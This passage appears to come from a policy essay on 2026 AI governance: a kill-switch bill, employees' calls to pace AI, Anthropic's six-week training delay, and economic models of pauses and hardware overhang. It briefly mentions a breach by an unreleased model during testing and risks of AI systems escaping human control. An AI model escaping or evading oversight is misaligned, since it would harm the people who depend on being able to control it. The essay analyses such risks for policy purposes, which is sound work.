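The bill would probably not have covered the July breach that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

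The bill covers only systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing at current American prices, and whose operator earns at least $500 million a year from them. Because the cost of matching a given system falls nearly fourfold a year, a newcomer that matched a leader's system a year later could fall outside the bill.

Critics fear that the bill would slow innovation and make safety worse. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer argues that companies that might otherwise compete on safety would do only the legal minimum. Although the bill began with fear of AI, some supporters want AI to develop faster and think the bill would help. In the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, said that "brakes are the reason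 cars go fast" and that the bill would let American AI accelerate.

By 26 November the bill was still waiting in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new session in January.

### More than a thousand employees ask for brakes

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

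The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

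This warning differed from the 2023 letter because the people giving it built the systems. They also asked for much less, since signers only had to support having a way to slow down later, not slowing down now. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

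Most employees did not sign. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count from the first evening, which used LinkedIn to estimate each company's size. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people signed at a higher rate. Many who did not sign may never have seen the statement.

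The breach only partly explains the statement. Nolan thinks it alarmed people inside the companies, and it surely made some of them more willing to sign. But Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause. It did so on 4 June, when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Progress in AI was therefore a common cause of the breach, the warning and the employees' belief in the warning.

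That same week, on 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 200 other companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which OpenAI later signed. Open-weight models help newcomers catch up, which makes any later slowdown harder to organise. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, attacked his rivals' talk of doom on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### "They could just stop"

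Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." Axios offers the usual defence that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Grace's ordinary arms race. If so, each company would keep racing even if it were certain that the others had stopped, so their shared concern cannot stop the race unless somebody enforces a deal.

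But the companies may be closer to the game in which Grace's players do best by copying each other. With the larger loss from disaster, that game applies when the chance of disaster is between about 8% and 90%. Soares, who criticised the statement as too soft, wrote that experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at either 2–20% or above 90%. Much of the lower range is above 8%, so many people at these companies may be willing to stop if they can be sure that others will.

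This helps explain a comment by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, that he signed partly because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. It also partly answers Sinofsky, since in Grace's game a company that stops alone still does worse than one that carries on. His criticism is stronger when it comes to small steps, because a company can move staff from capabilities to safety, or check its sandboxes again, without waiting for a treaty.

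The other main objection is that China would not wait. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China should wait if American companies paced themselves. Amodei accepts much of this objection. He wrote in a September 2026 essay that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

The objection therefore limits how long a slowdown could last but doesn't rule one out. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail closed ones by about six months in at least one dangerous skill. If the overall lead is also six months, a six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of it. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and he particularly doubts that China would push much beyond what American companies had already reached. If he is right, some of the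 pressure to race comes from exaggerated fear, as it did with the German atomic bomb.

### From a promise to a six-week delay

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a dire public warning. On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed it. Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of the year's earlier calls to slow down.

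Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei also wanted governments to agree on limits, starting with bans on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder to agree on, and a full pause harder still. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know they wanted favourable regulation or votes.

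On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. Smaller experiments continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from building capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic will also wait two weeks after training a model that advances the field before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

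Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors when it filed in October to sell shares to the public. It kept releasing models, with one ten days after the September essay and two more ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because lying in a share prospectus can bring legal penalties.

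The evaluators' access has also been narrower than the companies promised. Mowshowitz writes that both companies have given outsiders access but, to protect trade secrets, not on the same terms as employees.

Anthropic's six-week delay is still the best evidence so far that concern about AI can slow a leading company's training, and the move of staff to safety work is what people who gave the warnings hoped for. But the delay is only about a tenth of the 13 or 14 months by which warnings may have brought forward models like GPT-3. It also affects only one company, and its rivals can continue training. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, which will let Anthropic buy much more compute when it resumes training.

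### Washington and Beijing

The American government has slowed some releases and encouraged almost everything else. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which stayed offline until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, concludes that these measures amount to licensing in practice, although the order says it requires no licence.

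This is a stronger intervention than anything that followed the letters of 2023 and 2025, and a model's abilities seem to have prompted it. In April, Anthropic had revealed that Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Officials who had paid little attention to arguments about extinction understood the threat of a model that could break into their computers. They restricted access to finished models but not training, so a company could keep using a withheld model to build the next one.

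The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump rejected the call for companies to slow down, and on the Monday he wrote that the government already had enough power over them. The Greek news site Reporter (2026) quotes his post, in which he complained of a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and said that whoever won AI would win outright. Opponents of warnings fear this reaction. But he had made competition with China the basis of his AI policy long before September, so the warning gave him an occasion to repeat his view but probably did not create it.

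China has combined promotion with control for even longer. Since 2017 its official plan has been to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots. Berkowitz wrote in September 2026 that nobody in China was having similar doubts about speed. That became less true on 3 November, when the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

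The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* Its author warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

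China has therefore moved faster on rules, but there is no public sign that it has slowed its developers. A chip shortage caused by American export controls is still the main constraint on its companies. The essay nonetheless counts against the assumption that Chinese leaders will respond to talk of catastrophe only by racing. It may also make Amodei's hardest proposals slightly more realistic, since a government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to negotiate.

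### Why a rise after a warning proves little

Investment in AI rose after each of these warnings. On 29 October 2025, a week after the superintelligence statement, Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for the year from $85 billion to at least $91 billion. No one seriously attributes the increase to the statement. Alphabet had already raised the figure by $10 billion in July, before the statement, and customers were asking for more computing power than it could supply.

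Spending was rising throughout this period, which makes the effect of any warning hard to identify. The largest technology companies' capital spending roughly tripled in two years, or grew by about 73% a year and 32% every six months. A warning published on any date in that period would, on average, have been followed by a 32% rise over the next six months, even if nobody had read it. To show that a warning had an effect, a researcher would have to find growth above that trend.

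Timing makes it harder to tell whether warnings increase investment. Companies order chips and plan data centres long before they pay for them, so much of the spending in the months after a warning reflects earlier decisions. The warnings also came soon after striking progress, as with GPT-4 in 2023 and the Hugging Face breach in 2026. Progress attracts investors and frightens researchers, so investment and alarm will rise together even if neither affects the other.

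Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its delay. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but MSCI, a company that compiles stock market indexes, was also adding the shares to several of its indexes that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy them. The Tech Trenches blogger could not say how much each factor contributed to the rise.

The longer trend does not support the idea that more warnings mean faster growth. According to Epoch AI, sales of AI computing power grew fastest in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the first rush after ChatGPT. Sales have grown much more slowly since, although warnings have become more frequent and come from more powerful people. This doesn't show that warnings slowed growth, because during a chip shortage extra demand leads partly to higher prices and longer waits rather than more sales.

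### What risk messages do to public opinion

The public has mostly agreed with warnings about extinction but given them little attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which about 60% of people say they worry about losing control of AI. But people rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager who had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot.

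Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which messages would move people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the superintelligence statement, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups.

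The method compares messages with one another, so it can't show whether the weakest ones persuade a few people or none. The researchers also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. They measured which messages people found compelling, which may differ from what people would act on. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that fear of extinction alone will produce a mass movement. It also weakens the fear that warnings will lead the public to demand a race, since a message that doesn't interest most people is unlikely to have that effect.

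Other surveys link worry with support for restraint. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and finds that those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favour slowing it down or banning some advanced systems. This is a correlation, and an existing dislike of AI may have shaped both answers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, and finds that Republicans moved towards majority support for regulation. ChatGPT and the pause letter both appeared between the two surveys, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

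Experiments can show how warnings affect readers, because researchers decide at random who reads what. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against Kayser-Bril's claim that talk of extinction distracts people, at least ordinary readers.

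The closest thing to a test of whether warnings encourage racing is a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, which asked 2,000 American adults about military competition with China in AI. People who had first read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more with cooperating to avoid one than with investing more in military AI. Those who had read a nationalist message, or nothing, agreed with the two about equally.

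That warning was about the race itself, and there seems to be no published experiment on whether reading that AI could kill everyone makes people keener for their own country to build it first. Such an experiment would be simple to run, but even a clear result would describe only ordinary voters. Warnings could still speed up AI development if just one minister or billionaire reacted differently from everybody else, as Musk did in 2015.

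## Whether slowing down stores up a faster jump later

Warnings could make AI more dangerous even if they succeed in slowing it down. Suppose they persuade governments to ban progress in AI for five years, while factories keep making more and better chips. When the ban ends, developers can train far larger systems than before, and several years of progress may happen within months. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new generation of systems, and the public less time to get used to it.

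The overhang argument differs from the claim that warnings inspire people to build AI. A pause would not normally make powerful AI arrive sooner, because developers who stop for five years and then catch up still get there no earlier than if they had never stopped. Only the last stretch of development would go faster, so the argument depends on that speed being dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of the extra years of preparation.

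### Building sooner to avoid the jump

Altman gave this argument in February 2023 as one of his reasons for wanting AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. It implies that a company makes the world safer by building quickly, since each new model uses hardware that could otherwise enable a sudden jump.

The reasoning works only if the supply of chips doesn't depend much on AI. That was roughly true in 2012, when video gamers paid for the development of the graphics cards that trained AlexNet. Since ChatGPT, AI companies and their investors have paid for much of the growth in chip production. By early 2024 Altman was reportedly seeking trillions of dollars for new chip factories, and a year later he helped announce the Stargate data centres.

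The chip shortage of 2026 partly supports Altman, because companies used up most of the slack that existed in 2020. But they did so by spending previously unspent money on a far larger stock of chips, which they could use all at once if someone found a much better method.

OpenAI has since said, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI development, rather than any one laboratory, company or interest group.

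### The search for a precedent

If pauses in other technologies had often ended in a jump, that would be a good reason to expect one in AI. Jeffrey Heninger looked for such cases in AI Impacts' 2023 report *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and his short answer was "No."

Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track the cost and production of a technology over time, and from 21 case studies that AI Impacts had collected for its research on sudden progress. He searched for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause had to come from something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, and the rapid growth had to come from better inputs.

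The nearest match was the land speed record. Drivers stopped setting records in 1939 because of the Second World War, and made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the earlier trend before another pause. Heninger noted that few people spent much money on the record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

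Progress in optical cables paused for a technical reason, although the graph looks even more like an overhang. Engineers needed three simultaneous changes to get from the third generation of cables to the fourth, so the improvement came late and all at once. Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing in general improved. He couldn't find good data on production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

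People rarely expect a technology to catch up fully after a slowdown, and nuclear power is an example. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. If they believed progress had been accumulating ever since, they would extend the 1960s trend to the present and expect reactors to be a million times cheaper.

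Heninger suggested three reasons why technologies seldom catch up:

- **Governments rarely lift a ban completely.** The people who won it usually defend it, while the industry that opposes it has less money and influence than before. After biologists ended their pause on recombinant DNA, for example, strict guidelines replaced it.
- **A ban drives away money and talent.** Investors can return quickly, but students and researchers who have chosen other careers may not.
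- **A ban reduces demand for the input.** AI developers buy a large share of the world's graphics chips, so chip makers would probably improve their products more slowly if AI development stopped. Builders of record-breaking cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines.

The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. An overhang requires a single input that keeps improving for other customers while the technology itself is paused. Most technologies have no such input, so they could not have developed an overhang even if pauses normally produce one in technologies that do. Heninger did not count how many of his cases met this condition. If only five did, the one partial match would be a rate of one in five, which is not very reassuring.

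The naval treaties that began in 1922 are another imperfect case. They limited the leading naval powers' warships, while aircraft kept improving for other uses. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and built 141 more carriers before the war ended, most of them small escort carriers. The war explains most of that increase. But an AI pause could also end because rivals stopped trusting one another, which would give them a strong reason to use their stored hardware as fast as they could.

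Heninger's second reason is also somewhat weaker than it was. He was thinking of technologies that depend on promises of future profit, but AI products now have more than a billion users. A ban on stronger models would still leave companies with a large business selling the existing ones.

### Retracing the path with less compute

An overhang lets developers go faster, but they could use the extra hardware for something else. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan works out what this would mean for a laboratory that pauses. Gan divides the laboratory's compute among research on more capable AI, safety research, and serving customers.

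Call the laboratory's total compute at time *t* *K*(*t*), and suppose it grows at a constant rate *G*. Without a pause, the laboratory spends a share *x*₀ of it on capability research. If it starts τ months late, it can follow exactly the same path with the smaller share *x*₀e^(−*G*τ), because

*x*₀e^(−*G*τ) × *K*(τ + *u*) = *x*₀*K*(*u*).

The right side is the research compute that the laboratory would have used *u* months into its original schedule. The left side is what it uses at the same stage after the delay. The two are equal, so the laboratory reaches every level of capability exactly τ months late.

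Suppose a laboratory has the equivalent of 800 chips, uses 400 of them for capability research, and quadruples its compute every year. If it delays its research plan by a year, it will have 3,200 chips and need only 400 of them, or one eighth, to start. The original plan also required four times as much compute each year, so the share can stay at one eighth. The laboratory can use the rest to serve customers or make AI safer.

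A delay would shrink the share of the world's AI compute that the laboratory needs, but only if compute kept growing. The world's raw AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that rate, a one-year delay would cut the share from a half to about a fifth. If the pause stopped compute from growing, the laboratory would still need half.

The equation requires very few assumptions, but Gan's estimates of risk require many. The estimates cover the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. Several of their inputs come from an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

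| Input to the model | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance with strong regulation | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Delay before a rival catches up | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Growth of compute | Fourfold a year | Assumption |
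| Effect of four times the research compute | Research goes twice as fast | Assumption |
| Compute for capability, safety and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumption |
| Effect of better AI on AI research | Ten times as fast by the end | Assumption |
| Effect of a month of ordinary safety research | Removes 8.3% of later danger | Fitted to the 40% figure |

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and Gan describes the inputs as judgements rather than estimates. The 75% is also much higher than the 5–10% that the typical AI researcher gives in surveys, although those surveys don't cover exactly the same event. The results are therefore most useful for comparing policies.

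### Danger per month and danger per step

Whether a pause makes AI safer depends partly on where the danger comes from. Some of it comes from having a dangerous system in use, since every extra month gives it another chance to escape control. Gan, following Bostrom, calls this state hazard. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, which Gan calls step hazard.

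Slowing down increases the danger from systems in use, because people spend longer with each of them. It doesn't change the danger from new advances in capability, because developers still make the same advances. A slowdown therefore makes people safer only if they use the extra time to reduce the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to a smaller share of compute would raise the total risk.

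A complete pause works differently because the laboratory has more compute when it resumes. Suppose it stops for a year at the start of Gan's 18-month period, then puts half its compute into capability research again. It now has four times as much compute as when it stopped, so its research initially goes twice as fast. It completes the 18 months of research in about 11 months and finishes only 5.2 months late.

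In Gan's model, this sprint is slightly safer, not more dangerous as the overhang argument implies, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. The model adds up the danger over the whole period, and a total of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). Without the pause, the total is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%. Waiting for a year with the first, relatively safe system adds about 0.03, but moving faster through the later, much more dangerous systems removes about 0.20. The total falls to 1.21, and the probability of catastrophe to about 70%.

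The pause helps here because the early systems are much less dangerous than the late ones. If every system were equally dangerous, the pause would add risk by making the whole period longer. A year's pause also raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8, because people would spend that year with a system that is already dangerous.

The result also depends on how the danger of new steps changes with speed. Suppose developers must take ten steps, and at one step a month the danger is 1% a month. Over ten months, the dangers add up to 10%. If doubling the speed doubles the monthly danger, the total is still 10%, from five months at 2%. But if it quadruples the monthly danger, the total is 20%, from five months at 4%. That could happen if people make more mistakes when they hurry, or have no time to learn from one step before taking the next.

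Gan assumes that the danger rises only in proportion to speed. If it rose with the square of speed instead, and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, the sprint after the pause would add about 0.29 to the total, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 78% instead of falling to 70%. Whether a pause followed by a sprint raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on this untested assumption.

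In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion about technology in general. (Aschenbrenner also wrote the 2024 essays that urged America to race.) The two argue that if a risky technology already exists, stagnation isn't safe, because people remain exposed to the technology. Growth can bring protective technologies sooner and make societies rich enough to pay for more safety. The rate of growth that minimises risk is therefore typically above zero and may be high. But they add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth makes the transition riskier if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation.

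A laboratory that retraces its original path after a pause avoids this problem, since it never moves faster than it would have without the pause. In Gan's main scenario, pausing for a year at the start and moving the capability researchers' compute to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the laboratory then retraces its path. The chance is 20% with a similar pause that begins in month 1.5 and ends in a sprint. Most of the benefit therefore remains despite the sprint, although this comparison again assumes that speed itself isn't especially dangerous.

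A more cautious laboratory could put all its compute into safety for a year, then all its spare compute while it retraces its path. The risk would fall to 2%, or to 8% if safety research were only 0.69 times as productive as assumed. But the laboratory would serve no customers for 30 months, and few companies would choose that. Gan studies what a rule could achieve if laboratories followed it, and leaves open how to make them comply.

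### Whether to pause early or late

An early pause exposes people to less danger while they wait, but researchers may learn less from it because the systems they most need to understand don't exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers this a strong reason to pause late. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the weeks and months after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their work, and then to slow once the easiest problems are solved.

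In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice resembles Altman's, but Bostrom bases the case for moving quickly mainly on what would be best for people alive today, rather than on the overhang. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. In his simplest model, launching it at once would increase their life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Someone who also cares about future generations has much less reason to accept such odds.

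Bostrom lists an overhang among many ways a pause could backfire. Hardware and algorithms might improve so much during a pause that progress afterwards would be explosive, or that people could run a dangerous system on an ordinary computer, where no government could control it. If the pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one. He also warns that campaigning for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between countries, which is another instance of the attention hazard.

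Gan's model compares early and late pauses directly. If knowledge from weak systems still protects people from strong ones, the best time to start a year's pause is at the beginning. If instead safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, and half of any early knowledge becomes useless along the way, the best starting point moves to month 9.2. But waiting until then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at once, so the gain is small even under conditions that favour delay.

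The AI Futures Project also wants most of the extra time to come late. In August 2026, the week after employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, it proposed four ways for the American government to control the pace:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers.
2. **Minimum shares of compute.** For example, companies would use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish.
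3. **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use AI to help develop AI only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
4. **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would hold it below a ceiling such as 1% a month.

The group considers the last option the best if governments can carry it out well, because it slows companies down only when they are doing something dangerous. It dislikes fixed shares partly because most of the extra time they provide comes early. But when Gan tested the options under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, minimum shares reduced the risk every time, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. A risk ceiling's effect ranged from reducing the risk by 74 points to increasing it by 24. A ceiling can hold companies back at a late stage, when waiting is dangerous, and it helps little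 if safety research is progressing slowly.

Fixed shares could still produce an overhang, even with no new chips. Under the 70% and 25% minimums, a company has 5% of its compute left for capability research. If the government dropped the rule and the company went back to using half its compute for this research, its research compute would immediately rise tenfold. In Gan's model, this would make research about three times as fast. The government could reduce the jump by lowering the minimums gradually, if it still controlled the timing.

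### Agreements that let hardware grow

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a slowdown imposed by American rules alone could probably last only about that long. An agreement between the two countries could last much longer, and more hardware could accumulate in that time.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a detailed plan for an agreement to delay superintelligence. In its scenario, the United States and China delay it from 2030 to 2040. They restrict dangerous software improvements but keep building large amounts of computing capacity, which they use to run AI that is easier to understand.

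Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares slowing AI development while compute keeps growing to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Under Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore go 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and a year's progress could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would go about 600 times as fast, and a year's progress could take less than a day. Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that the agreement had forbidden them to use.

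A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that compute can't shorten everything. Some experiments take a week however many chips the laboratory owns. If a tenth of the year's work had to proceed at its normal speed, the explosion would take at least 36 days, even with unlimited compute. That would still be very fast, but governments might have time to notice and respond.

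The AI Futures Project's answer to the problem is what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the other country to keep running. If one side broke the agreement, the other would withdraw permission and destroy the data centres.

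Forethought doubts that a government would do this. The cheating country would probably destroy its rival's data centres in return, so enforcing the agreement would wreck much of the rival's own economy, and the rival might decide to race instead. Forethought therefore leans towards doing the opposite of Plan A at first, by halting the growth of hardware and letting software advance slowly, mainly because countries could build more data centres later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. It concedes that better software is easier for a secret project to steal, and that gaining ability through larger models is probably safer.

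Growth in hardware could also break an agreement long before its planned end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause together, one six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it secretly resumed development. After two years of growth in compute, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader has less and less time to discover any cheating and respond, so it must spend more on monitoring.

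In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement unsustainable. Gan assumed how much each country values winning and avoiding catastrophe, so these figures are only illustrative. But the main effect follows directly from the growth of compute, and it is a serious problem for Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

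### Whether a pause would also slow the chips

All these estimates would shrink if a pause reduced investment in hardware, as Heninger expected. The compute used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year, mostly because of higher spending rather than better chips. Over a five-year ban, that growth would allow a training run 3,125 times as large. Better chips alone, improving 1.4-fold a year, would allow one 5.4 times as large for the same money. The 3,125-fold jump would therefore require companies to keep increasing their spending on AI hardware for five years while the law forbade them to build better AI.

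AI companies might keep buying chips for a while during a pause, because they also need chips to serve customers. But a pause would free a great deal of their existing capacity to serve them. Under Gan's assumptions about how a company divides its compute, moving all of it to customers would give them 2.2 times as much. If their use grew 2.6-fold a year, they would fill the extra capacity in about ten months, and until then the company would have little need to buy more chips. Demand might grow more slowly if customers lost interest in models that had stopped improving, or faster if lower prices led them to find many new uses.

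Companies order chips far in advance, so a pause of a few months would hardly affect the supply of hardware, but it would also leave little time for hardware to accumulate. If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, as in Gan's model, then after its six-week delay it will begin the postponed training with about 17% more compute than it had on the original date. In the model, that would make its research about 8% faster.
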